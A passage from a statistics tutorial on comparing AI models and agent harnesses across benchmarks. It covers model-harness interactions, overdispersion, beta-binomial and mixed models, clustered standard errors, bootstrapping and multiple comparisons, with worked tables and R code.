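Much of that statistic comes from three pairings of model and harness that solved few issues. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved only two in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that accepts actions only as a shell command in the visible part of a reply. Some of the model's replies contained reasoning but no visible text. Nvidia's Nemotron solved 14 issues in each of two other harnesses. Without these three pairings, the statistic falls to 45.05 on 3 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about one in a billion.

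Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changed places between two harnesses. On the 411 issues with usable results for both models in both harnesses, they solved:

| Harness | Qwen | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 62 | 88 |
| SWE-agent | 101 | 79 |
| Both | 163 | 167 |

Averaged over the two harnesses, the models are almost tied, as in the example with databases and interfaces. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance. In mini-SWE-agent, Nemotron alone solved 47 issues and Qwen alone solved 21. In SWE-agent, Nemotron alone solved 18 and Qwen alone solved 40. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.01 in both cases.

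Zarzycki kept one run per issue in each configuration, so we cannot separate run-to-run noise from finer interactions, such as a harness that suits Qwen on particular issues. Qwen solved 100 issues in the DeepSeek harness and 101 in SWE-agent, but only 63 in both, so the outcomes differed on 75 issues. The two harnesses may suit different issues, but two repeats of a single configuration would also differ on some. The probability that two repeats differ is twice the variance within tasks. If that variance is half the total, roughly the average in the SWE-bench runs of Bjarnason and colleagues, two repeats at a pass rate of 24.5% would differ on $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.245 \times 0.755 = 18.5\%$ of issues. That is 76 of the 411 issues, so noise alone could explain all 75 differences.

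The evidence for an interaction between model and harness is stronger, because independent noise largely averages out over hundreds of issues. The estimated interaction could still include the effects of anything that affected a whole configuration, such as a slow server. Another concern is that 782 of the 4,956 runs in the main test replaced earlier runs, most of which had failed. When Zarzycki used only original runs, the statistic was still 172.43.

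### How large are these interactions?

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated their size from 166 submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, each with one result on all 500 tasks. The analysis uses an explanatory item response model, which extends the Rasch equation by splitting each submission's ability into the sum of a model effect, a harness effect and an effect for the model-harness pair. All three are treated as random draws. If ability were just the model effect plus the harness effect, the pair effects would have zero variance.

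Across the whole leaderboard, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, harnesses for 38% and model-harness pairs for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data often could not separate model effects from harness effects. Bulut repeated the analysis on 35 submissions in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. In this smaller analysis, models accounted for 81% of the variance, harnesses for 14% and pairs for 5%. Dropping the pair effects from it gave a likelihood-ratio statistic of 184.9 on one degree of freedom, so model and harness effects are not strictly additive.

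Bulut calls the departure small, which is fair as a share of variance but less fair when choosing between two systems. In the smaller analysis, the effects of model and harness pairs had a standard deviation of 0.56 in log-odds. On a task with even odds, an effect of that size changes the success probability by up to 14 percentage points (0.56 divided by four), more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard. When Bulut predicted a pair's score from its model and harness, which had appeared in other submissions but never together, the average error was 7.4 points. Using the average score of the model's other submissions gave an error of 7.2 points.

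The pair effect also includes more than the interaction between model and harness, because two submissions with the same labels may use different harness versions or numbers of retries. For 24 submissions whose model and harness had already appeared together, the nominal 95% prediction intervals contained the actual ability only 58% of the time. Data errors can also look like interactions. One Gemini 3 Pro submission reported a score of 69.6%, but its results file marked every task as a failure. Including this file and another broken one would have raised the variance of the pair effects from 0.29 to 1.67.

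Results were similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts for most tasks and 62,682 in all. Models accounted for 88% of the variance, harnesses for 8% and pairs for 4%. The pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.31, or at most 8 points.

### Why counts can vary too much

If the $n$ runs in a cell are independent and have the same success probability $p$, the number of successes has variance $np(1-p)$. Unlike the normal distribution, the binomial has no separate parameter for its spread. When counts vary more than the fitted model predicts (overdispersion), the equation may give some cells the wrong probability because it lacks an interaction or a condition, or the runs may share something that makes them pass or fail together, such as a server fault, a date or a software version.

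Changes in the success probability cause overdispersion only when several runs share them. Suppose a model passes a task 80% of the time when a web service is working well and 40% of the time when it is slow, and the two states are equally likely. If the state changes independently from run to run, every run passes with probability 0.6, and the number of passes in 20 runs has the binomial variance of $20 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 4.8$. If all 20 runs take place on the same day and the service stays in one state throughout, the variance is 20, and the standard deviation rises from 2.2 passes to 4.5.

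In general, if any two runs in a cell have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the count is

$$np(1-p)\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is 1/6. The factor in brackets grows with the number of runs, so each extra run on the same day adds less information than the one before. Any number of runs on the same day provides at most as much information as $1/\rho = 6$ independent runs.

### The running example over four days

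Suppose that the 80 runs in the running example took place over four days, with five runs per cell each day, and that a web service got slower during the week:

| Model and task | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| B, easy | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| A, hard | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| B, hard | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 15 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 43 |

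The totals on the right give no hint of the problem, because each combines all four days equally. An analyst can detect it only by keeping the days separate, which makes 16 cells of five runs. The Pearson dispersion statistic compares the squared errors with their binomial variances:

$$\hat\phi = \frac{1}{\text{cells} - \text{parameters}} \sum \frac{(y - n\hat p)^2}{n\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

The dispersion estimate $\hat\phi$ should be close to 1 if the binomial model is right. For A on the easy task on day 4, the expected number of passes under the additive model is 4.51, with a variance of 0.44, so the 3 observed passes contribute 5.2 to the Pearson statistic. The 16 contributions add up to 23.3. Dividing by $16 - 3 = 13$ gives $\hat\phi = 1.79$, with a p-value of about 0.04. The p-value is approximate because some expected counts are below one. With one run per cell, the statistic cannot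 detect correlation between runs.

The simplest remedy is the quasi-binomial model. It keeps the estimates, assumes that every variance is $\phi$ times the binomial one, and multiplies the standard errors by $\sqrt{\hat\phi}$, here 1.34. A better remedy, when the cause is known, is to add it to the equation as a condition, with one effect for each day. The results are:

| Analysis | Gap in log-odds | Standard error | p-value | Gap in points | Standard error in points |
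|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, days ignored | 0.855 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 12.5 | 8.6 |
| Quasi-binomial | 0.855 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Binomial, with day effects | 1.19 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 12.5 | 7.2 |

The slow service affected both models alike, so it largely cancels when the analyst compares them within each day. The quasi-binomial correction assumes that the excess errors are independent across cells, so it overstates the uncertainty of the comparison. As with task effects, including day effects makes the log-odds gap larger because odds ratios are non-collapsible.

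```r
days <- data.frame(
  task  = rep(c("easy", "easy", "hard", "hard"), each = 4),
  model = factor(rep(c("A", "B", "A", "B"), each = 4), levels = c("B", "A")),
  day   = factor(rep(1:4, times = 4)),
  pass  = c(5,5,5,3, 5,5,4,2, 3,2,1,0, 2,1,0,0),
  runs  = 5)

f <- glm(cbind(pass, runs - pass) ~ 0 + task + model,
         family = binomial, data = days)
sum(residuals(f, "pearson")^2) / df.residual(f)    # 1.79
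summary(update(f, family = quasibinomial))
summary(update(f, . ~ . + day))
```

The quasi-binomial correction can also be too small. If a fault affects only A's provider, all of A's cells fail together, and treating them as independent understates the uncertainty. In the worst case, all of A's runs are on days 1 and 2 and all of B's are on days 3 and 4, so no analysis can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the day. Evaluators can avoid this by alternating the models throughout the experiment and recording the date and software version of every run.

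A large $\hat\phi$ may also hide an interaction between model and task. In the example with databases and interfaces, $\hat\phi$ is 13.3, and the quasi-binomial model would give an estimated gap of zero with a standard error of 1.67. A reader would conclude that the data are very noisy, even though each model is clearly better at one of the tasks.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model describes the extra variation with a probability distribution. Each cell draws its own success probability from a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$, which the model and task effects determine, and concentration $\kappa$. With $\alpha = \mu\kappa$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$, and with $B$ for the beta function, the probability of $y$ passes in $n$ runs is

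$$P(y) = \binom{n}{y}\frac{B(y+\alpha,\; n-y+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The runs in a cell then have correlation $\rho = 1/(\kappa+1)$, so a small $\kappa$ means strong overdispersion. In the four-day example, setting $1 + 4\rho$ equal to 1.79 gives $\rho \approx 0.2$ and $\kappa \approx 4$.

Unlike the quasi-binomial model, the beta-binomial has a full likelihood, so an analyst can compare it with the binomial or use it to predict new counts. It also gives large cells less extra weight, because runs within a cell are correlated. But it still assumes that cells vary independently, so it would not account for a problem that lowered success rates in every cell on the same day.

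*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026 workshop) adds a single $\kappa$ to a Bayesian version of the Rasch equation and applies it to the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and to Toolathlon, a benchmark of agents that use software tools. The beta-binomial version fitted both much better than the binomial one. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard analysis substantially underestimated the uncertainty, so the evidence for a difference between two agents could be much weaker than it appeared there.

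*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover known security flaws, found the same pattern. The beta-binomial version of the Rasch equation raised the estimated log-likelihood of held-out data by 155, with a standard error of 21.4. *HoF-Bench* concludes that repeated passes over the same code are more correlated than binomial sampling allows. Letting the gap between strong and weak models vary from flaw to flaw did not improve the predictions.

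Neither result shows that the runs were dependent. A model that is unusually good at one task has a success probability above the Rasch prediction in that cell, and the beta-binomial treats this interaction as overdispersion. The extra parameter in *HoF-Bench* rules out only one simple kind of interaction. Repeating the same cells on another date would help distinguish such interactions from dependence caused by a temporary fault, because only the interactions should reappear.

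Some papers use the same distribution for a different purpose. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fits one beta-binomial to each model's results on 99 programming problems, without task effects. The fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are far below 1, so most success probabilities are close to 0 or 1. This spread reflects differences in problem difficulty and would be present even if all runs were independent. A small $\kappa$ is therefore evidence of overdispersion only when the equation already includes task effects.

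### Repeatable differences that are not ability

A fault that persists through an experiment can produce a statistically significant difference that reappears in every repeat. This happened in a controlled comparison of harnesses on GAIA in 2026, in which five models attempted 139 questions three times in each of three harnesses. The first harness ran a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, the second had separate planning, acting and rating roles, and the third made a plan and then carried it out.

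During the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own client software could not read. This defect ended 314 runs, all by Claude models in the two harnesses with a planning step. These six pairings of model and harness had 834 runs in each round of attempts, and the defect ended five runs in the first round, 67 in the second and 242 in the third. More attempts during the third round would have made the estimates look more precise without removing the error that the defect caused in them.

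The effect on Claude Opus depended on the difficulty of the questions:

| Questions | Harness | All runs | Without affected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easier) | Simple loop | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Level 1 (easier) | Plan, then execute | 70.4% | 83.6% |
| Level 2 (harder) | Simple loop | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Level 2 (harder) | Plan, act and rate | 69.8% | 83.7% |

On the easier questions, the simple loop led by 12.6 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 23. The defect created this apparent lead, which disappeared once the affected runs were removed. On the harder questions, removing those runs doubled the three-role harness's lead from 14 points to 28, the largest gap in the experiment, so the defect may have hidden half of that lead.

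The 28-point figure is also uncertain, because every affected run counted as a failure, and runs long enough to hit the error may have been on harder questions. The gap would be 14 points if all of them had failed anyway and 31 if all had passed. The likelihood-ratio statistic for an interaction between model and harness was 82.95 with the affected runs and 122.18 without them, on 8 degrees of freedom. Both are highly significant, so no one could have found the defect from the test alone. The simple loop also had a different web tool, so even a comparison without the error would not isolate the effect of the harness's structure.

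Faults in a task can affect every model. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, and pass rates rose most on tasks where earlier failures came from outdated dependencies, unsuitable computing resources or faulty specifications. Some tasks that no agent had solved became solvable. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench also adjusted each task's time, processors and memory, following the method of Anthropic's tests of infrastructure noise. It first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Agents had fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors were refusals or replies that exceeded the output limit.

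## Would the result hold on other tasks?

If model A scores higher than model B, a binomial logit model with fixed task effects can help show whether A is better on the tasks in the benchmark, but not whether it is better on tasks of that kind in general, including untested ones. The standard error covers only chance variation between runs, so it shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows, however few tasks there are.

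The running example has too few tasks to show the difference properly. Suppose that A and B also make 20 runs each at six more tasks:

| Task | A passes | B passes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 18 | 16 | +10 |
| 2 (hard) | 6 | 3 | +15 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 | +40 |
| 4 | 11 | 13 | −10 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | +30 |
| 6 | 16 | 17 | −5 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | +20 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 96 of 160 (60%) | 76 of 160 (47.5%) | +12.5 |

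The overall pass rates are the same as before, but the gap now varies a lot between tasks. In the logit model with task effects, A's estimated advantage is 0.62 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.25 and a p-value of 0.01. A is very probably better on these eight tasks, but the p-value for tasks of this kind in general is about 0.08.

### The variance of the average gap

Let $D_t$ be the true gap on task $t$, meaning A's success probability minus B's. With $m$ runs per model, the observed gap is $D_t$ plus a chance error, whose variance is

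$$\frac{p_{At}(1-p_{At}) + p_{Bt}(1-p_{Bt})}{m}$$

Let $s$ be the average of the numerator over tasks, and let $w$ be the variance of $D_t$ in the population that the tasks come from. If the tasks are independent draws from that population, each observed gap has variance $w + s/m$. Averaging $T$ such gaps divides the variance by $T$:

$$\text{variance of the average gap} = \frac{w}{T} + \frac{s}{Tm}$$

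More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second. If the question is only about the tasks in the benchmark, the $D_t$ are fixed numbers and the first term disappears. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes one model's benchmark score with the same two levels of sampling, but focuses on repeated runs because the set of tasks is usually fixed.

An evaluator can estimate both quantities from the eight tasks. The average of the observed $p(1-p)$ terms, multiplied by 20/19 to correct a small downward bias, gives $s = 0.41$. The eight observed gaps have a variance of 0.030. That figure estimates $w + s/m$, so $w$ is about $0.030 - 0.41/20 = 0.0095$, and the true gap has a standard deviation of about 10 points between tasks. With these values and eight tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are:

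| Runs per model at each task | Standard error for these eight tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind | False positives if the evaluator confuses the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 6% |
| 20 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 11% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 69% |

The last column assumes that the two models are equally good on average across the population of tasks, and that the evaluator tests the gap at the 5% level using the standard error for fixed tasks. Extra runs raise the false-positive rate because they only make the estimate of the gap on these eight tasks more precise. Adding tasks doesn't lower the rate either, because it shrinks the fixed-task and population standard errors by the same proportion.

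Miller writes $w$ as the variance of A's success probabilities plus the variance of B's, minus twice their covariance, so $w$ is small when the same tasks are hard for both models. It is rarely zero, because even under the additive logit model, the gap in percentage points changes with a task's difficulty.

Eight tasks are too few to detect a variation between tasks that is large enough to matter, so a non-significant test for an interaction between model and task is not a good reason to ignore $w$. In this example, Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the interaction is 8.8 on 7 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.27. Ignoring $w$ on that basis would bring back the p-value of 0.01.

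### Clark's fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". He illustrated it with a thought experiment by Edmund Coleman. Suppose that people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks a few nouns and a few verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results may reappear with new participants, as long as the words stay the same. Neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, because each experimenter allowed for variation among people but treated a handful of words as the whole language.

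In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when words differed little. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique had a profound effect on how researchers analysed studies of language and memory.

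In an evaluation of language models, runs take the place of people and tasks take the place of words. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, brought Clark's argument to this setting with about 37,000 answers from GPT-4. They asked for simple calculations and used 500 freshly generated inputs in nearly every condition, so that sampling noise was small. One task was to count how often a word appeared in a list. For lists of 20 items, GPT-4 was correct this often:

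| Version of the counting task | Correct |
|---|---|
| "mango" and "peach", equally likely | 48.2% |
| "airedale" and "aspidistra", equally likely | 29.6% |
| "mango" 70% likely, "peach" 30% | 30.8% |
| "mango" and "peach", with the list before the question | 76.2% |

The usual 95% margin of error for the first row is about 4 points, but it covers only other random lists of mangoes and peaches under the same wording. It does not cover GPT-4's general ability to count 20 items, because accuracy differed by up to 47 points between versions of the task that most people would consider equivalent. Ball and colleagues therefore treat the usual margin as a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

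Some changes had opposite effects on different tasks. Attaching a person's name to each of 11 numbers raised GPT-4's success rate at finding the median from 68% to 90%, but lowered its rate at sorting them from 95% to 52%. Someone who tested GPT-4 on only one of these tasks and assumed the effect would hold on the other would have been wrong.

GPT-4 is an old model, and the prompts asked for direct answers without step-by-step reasoning, so current systems may not show effects of this size. The argument about what a margin of error covers does not depend on how large the effects are. An evaluator who wants to generalise over wordings has to sample them, and the same is true of tasks.

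### Standard errors clustered by task

The simplest remedy is to keep the estimate and replace its standard error with a clustered one, which treats all the runs on one task as a single block. This method makes no assumption about how results within a block are related, and it measures uncertainty by how much results vary between blocks.

With two models and equal numbers of runs, the standard error of the average gap is the standard deviation of the gaps on each task divided by $\sqrt{T}$. The eight gaps have a standard deviation of 17.3 points, so the standard error is $17.3/\sqrt{8} = 6.1$ points. This agrees with the formula above because the observed gaps already contain both the variation between tasks and the run noise, which makes separate estimates of $w$ and $s$ unnecessary.

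With $T$ tasks, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error should be compared with a t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom. Here the ratio is 2.04, and the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.08 and a 95% interval from −2 to 27 points. The normal distribution would give a p-value of 0.04, so the result would be significant at the 5% level under the normal distribution but not under the t distribution.

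For the logit model, clustering raises the standard error of the log-odds gap from 0.25 to 0.30:

```r
d8 <- data.frame(
  task  = factor(rep(1:8, times = 2)),
  model = factor(rep(c("A", "B"), each = 8), levels = c("B", "A")),
  pass  = c(18,6,15,11,12,16,8,10,  16,3,7,13,6,17,4,10),
  runs  = 20)

gap <- (d8$pass[1:8] - d8$pass[9:16]) / 20
t.test(gap)                                    # 0.125, p = 0.08

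fit8 <- glm(cbind(pass, runs - pass) ~ 0 + task + model,
            family = binomial, data = d8)      # modelA: 0.62 (0.25)
library(sandwich)
V8 <- vcovCL(fit8, cluster = ~ task, type = "HC0")
sqrt(V8["modelA", "modelA"])                   # 0.30
```

Clustered standard errors require a reasonable number of independent blocks. If the gaps follow a normal distribution and the evaluator uses the normal threshold of 1.96 instead of one from the t distribution, the false-positive rate is 7% with 15 tasks, 9% with eight and 30% with two. Using the t distribution corrects this when the gaps are roughly normal, but one task with a very large gap can still distort the result.

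Tasks that share material are not independent blocks. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one of Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he clustered them by passage. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, clustering the translations of each problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The blocks should therefore be the largest groups that the benchmark's designers chose separately, such as passages, code repositories or original problems.

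### Resampling whole tasks

A bootstrap can also produce the interval, without a formula. The evaluator draws $T$ tasks at random from the benchmark with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a task is drawn, the evaluator includes all of its runs by every model. The evaluator then computes the average gap in this new data set, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the central 95% of the results as the interval.

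```r
boot <- replicate(10000, mean(sample(gap, replace = TRUE)))
quantile(boot, c(0.025, 0.975))                # about 0.015 to 0.24
```

Resampling single runs instead of tasks would test whether the result holds on the same fixed tasks. Resampling tasks and then the runs within each one would count the run noise twice, because each task's observed gap already includes it.

The bootstrap works for any summary, including medians, ratios and costs, but its intervals are too narrow when there are few tasks. In the example, the bootstrap interval runs from 1.5 to 24 points and excludes zero, while the t interval includes zero. The bootstrap interval is narrower because its standard error is $\sqrt{(T-1)/T}$ times the one used in the t interval, and because its percentiles don't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from eight numbers.

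*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* uses this bootstrap for its 15 tasks, with 10,000 draws that keep all five repetitions of a task together. The resulting intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those computed from single runs, such as Wilson intervals, and the difference is larger for some models. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% in the workspace (58 of 75 runs), with an interval of 57% to 93% from resampled tasks, compared with a Wilson interval of 67% to 85%.

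The study also resamples the same tasks for both sides of every comparison, so that shared difficulty cancels. It does not judge a difference by whether two separate intervals overlap. Its linear regression clusters the standard errors by task, and every effect that was significant under the normal distribution was also significant under a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom.

The wide intervals reflect real differences between tasks. The researchers separated the benefit of working interactively from the benefit of knowing the layout of the input files. Interaction raised success by 71 points on a task where agents had to convert a data file into a clean table and could run their program and look at the output. On a task where agents had to write a database query that they had no way to run, success fell by 2.5 points with interaction. An average over 15 tasks therefore depends heavily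 on how many of them let agents run what they write.

All 15 tasks come from a single project on urban mobility data, and the researchers describe their intervals as applying to this task set. Resampling these tasks can show how much the result depends on which of them the benchmark includes, but not how the result would change for data engineering elsewhere, such as in a bank.

### Random effects and random slopes

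A mixed model describes the population of tasks explicitly. With $x_m = 1$ for model A and $x_m = 0$ for model B, the equation is

$$\text{logit}(p_{mt}) = \mu + \alpha_t + (\beta + \delta_t)\,x_m$$

The random intercept $\alpha_t$ accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks, and the random slope $\delta_t$ accounts for differences in A's advantage between tasks. Both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and the software estimates their standard deviations. The parameter $\beta$ is A's average advantage in log-odds over the population of tasks.

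The random slope is essential for generalizing a comparison of language models to new tasks. Specifying tasks as random in the software is not enough by itself, because a mixed model with only a random intercept still assumes the same gap on every task. Its standard error for the gap is therefore about as small as with fixed task effects.

A calculation that meta-analysts use to combine medical trials approximates the fit by hand. As in the two-task example, each task has a log-odds gap $g_t$ and a variance $v_t$, the sum of the reciprocals of its four counts. With weights $u_t = 1/v_t$, the weighted average gap is 0.595. The weighted sum of squared deviations from it is $Q = \sum u_t (g_t - 0.595)^2 = 8.6$. If the true gap were the same everywhere, $Q$ would be about $T - 1 = 7$. The excess gives the variance of the slopes:

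$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(T-1)}{\sum u_t - \sum u_t^2 / \sum u_t} = \frac{1.62}{13.2} = 0.12$$

The standard deviation $\tau$ is therefore 0.35 in log-odds. Adding $\tau^2$ to each task's variance and averaging again gives $\beta = 0.60$ with a standard error of 0.29. The p-value is 0.07 from a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, and 0.04 from a normal distribution. In R, the function `glmer` fits the full model and reports p-values from the normal distribution:

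```r
library(lme4)
glmer(cbind(pass, runs - pass) ~ model + (1 + model | task),
      family = binomial, data = d8)
```

A mixed model also improves the estimates for individual tasks by pulling extreme ones towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. On task 3 the raw gap is 1.72 in log-odds. With 20 runs per model, that gap has a sampling variance of 0.49, so much of it could be luck, and the mixed model shrinks the estimate to 0.82.

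The mixed model needs more assumptions than clustered errors do. The effects must be roughly normal, and there must be enough tasks to estimate their spread. With eight tasks, $Q$ can easily fall below 7 by chance. The estimate of $\tau$ is then zero, and the standard error drops back to its value for fixed tasks without warning. If the true $\tau$ were 0.35, this would happen in about two of every five experiments like this one. Even with 36 tasks, nearly half of Lamberti's mixed models ended with a zero variance or a perfect correlation.

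Converting $\beta$ to percentage points with both random effects set to zero gives the predicted gap on a typical task, not the average gap over all tasks. To estimate the average, the evaluator has to simulate many tasks from the fitted distributions, predict both models' success rates on each, and average the differences.

### Mixed models on three benchmarks

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all similar questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended this distinction to AI evaluators in February 2026. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU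 Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. The percentages hardly depended on the method, but the intervals did. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as noise, although the questions are fixed. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid but wider than necessary. Using several runs per question narrowed them, and a mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as A and B do in the eight-task example.

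The mixed model's extra precision comes from its assumptions. Keller and colleagues found in simulations and real data that this precision was justified when the model was well specified. If most tasks in a benchmark are always passed or always failed, a normal distribution may describe their difficulty poorly, and a narrower interval is then no improvement. With a mixed model, the evaluator has some ways to check this, such as comparing the estimated difficulties with the assumed distribution.

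The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Separating the two kinds of variance also revealed differences that didn't show up in average scores. One group of models averaged about 83% both on puzzles about tables of data and on puzzles about logical fallacies. Results on the table puzzles were more consistent when a model answered the same question repeatedly, but varied more from one question to another.

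### The Bayesian version

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES is a software package for Bayesian mixed models. The user specifies a prior distribution for every parameter, including the spread between tasks, and the software combines these priors with the data. A prior can keep the estimated spread from collapsing to zero when there are few tasks, which is an advantage over `glmer`. But when the data contain little information about the spread, the prior largely determines the estimate.

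An example from Luettgau and colleagues shows this danger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, because most of the questions were reasoning questions. The HiBayES estimate was midway between the two domains, which is reasonable if both matter equally. The researchers treat this estimate as a guide to wider ability, but it rests on only two domains, and more questions from those two would not show how the model would do on a third. The prior for the standard deviation between domains had a scale of only 0.1, although the two accuracies are about 1.8 apart in log-odds.

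The evidence is better in their analysis of the 165 GAIA questions. Four models, two of them run at several levels of reasoning effort, made about ten attempts per question, for 11,650 runs in all. On most questions, models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues therefore compared a binomial model with a beta-binomial one, and the beta-binomial model predicted the data better. It also allows extra reasoning to help on some questions and not on others, much as a random slope would.

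More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results on easy, medium and hard questions. It improved o1's on easy and medium questions, but on hard ones the interval for the effect included zero. These estimates are more direct evidence that reasoning effort matters than the model comparison the researchers present as formal evidence. They compared a beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort with a binomial model that didn't, so some or all of the better fit could come from the change of distribution.

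Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two models equivalent when the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule is unsafe because a model with very few runs has a wide interval, which can easily contain another model's narrow one even if the true difference is large. Computing an interval for the difference between the two models avoids this problem.

### One or two tasks

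None of these remedies works on the original two-task example. The gaps there, 10 and 15 points, happen to be close together, so the clustered standard error is 2.5 points, less than a third of the 8.6 points due to run noise alone. The task bootstrap can produce only 10, 12.5 or 15 points, and its interval runs from 10 to 15. A t distribution with one degree of freedom gives a more realistic interval, from −19 to 44 points, but it is too wide to be useful. With a single task, no method can estimate $w$.

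An August 2026 comparison of programming languages had this problem despite many repeated runs. Coding agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a decoder for the zstd compression format from its published specification, 40 times per language at each of two effort levels. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Clojure programs failed some of the tests because they used a byte conversion that stops with an error on values from 128 to 255. At the highest effort, 5 of the 40 failed for this reason.

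At medium effort, 36 of 40 attempts failed. The Wilson interval for the failure rate is 77% to 96%, so the failures would almost certainly reappear in another 40 attempts at this task. But all 36 had the same cause, which matters only in programs that convert bytes in this way. Clojure did much better on the second task, a version of the document converter Pandoc. Repeating the decoder task 4,000 times would have given a more precise failure rate for that task, but it would not have revealed this difference.

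The same experiment was more informative about the general claim that agents work more cheaply in dynamically typed languages, where programmers need not declare each variable's type. On the decoder, these languages tended to score higher at lower cost at medium effort, but the advantage disappeared at the highest effort. One well-measured exception is enough to refute a claim about all tasks, but supporting a claim about the average over tasks requires many tasks.

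## When many models or prompts are compared, which differences are real?

A benchmark of $k$ models offers $k(k-1)/2$ pairs to compare, so ten models have 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and every pair gets its own test at the 5% level, about two pairs will look significantly different by chance. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the familywise error rate. For 45 independent tests it would be 90%. Pairs that share a model tend to go wrong together, which lowers the rate to 63%:

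| Models | Pairs | Familywise error rate without correction | z-score needed under Tukey's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 3 | 12% | 2.34 |
| 5 | 10 | 29% | 2.73 |
| 10 | 45 | 63% | 3.16 |
| 30 | 435 | 98% | 3.75 |

The last column is the z-score that a gap must reach to keep the familywise error rate at 5% when an evaluator compares all pairs in a large sample.

### A test that all models are equal

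Suppose that three more models, C, D and E, also make 20 runs at each of the two original tasks:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Total | Average log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 6 | 24 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| B | 16 | 3 | 19 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| C | 17 | 4 | 21 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| D | 19 | 9 | 28 | 1.34 | 0.43 |
| E | 13 | 2 | 15 | −0.84 | 0.42 |

A sensible first step is an omnibus test of whether the five models differ at all. The likelihood-ratio statistic for removing the model effects is 15.6 on four degrees of freedom (p = 0.0035), so the models are very unlikely to be equally good.

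An omnibus test is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and it can detect several small differences even when no pair of models differs clearly. But it does not identify which models differ. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports a highly significant omnibus test for four models, with a chi-squared statistic of 38.1 on three degrees of freedom. Only the six pairwise comparisons showed that the models formed two tiers, with each model in the upper tier 6.7 to 8.7 points ahead of each model in the lower one.

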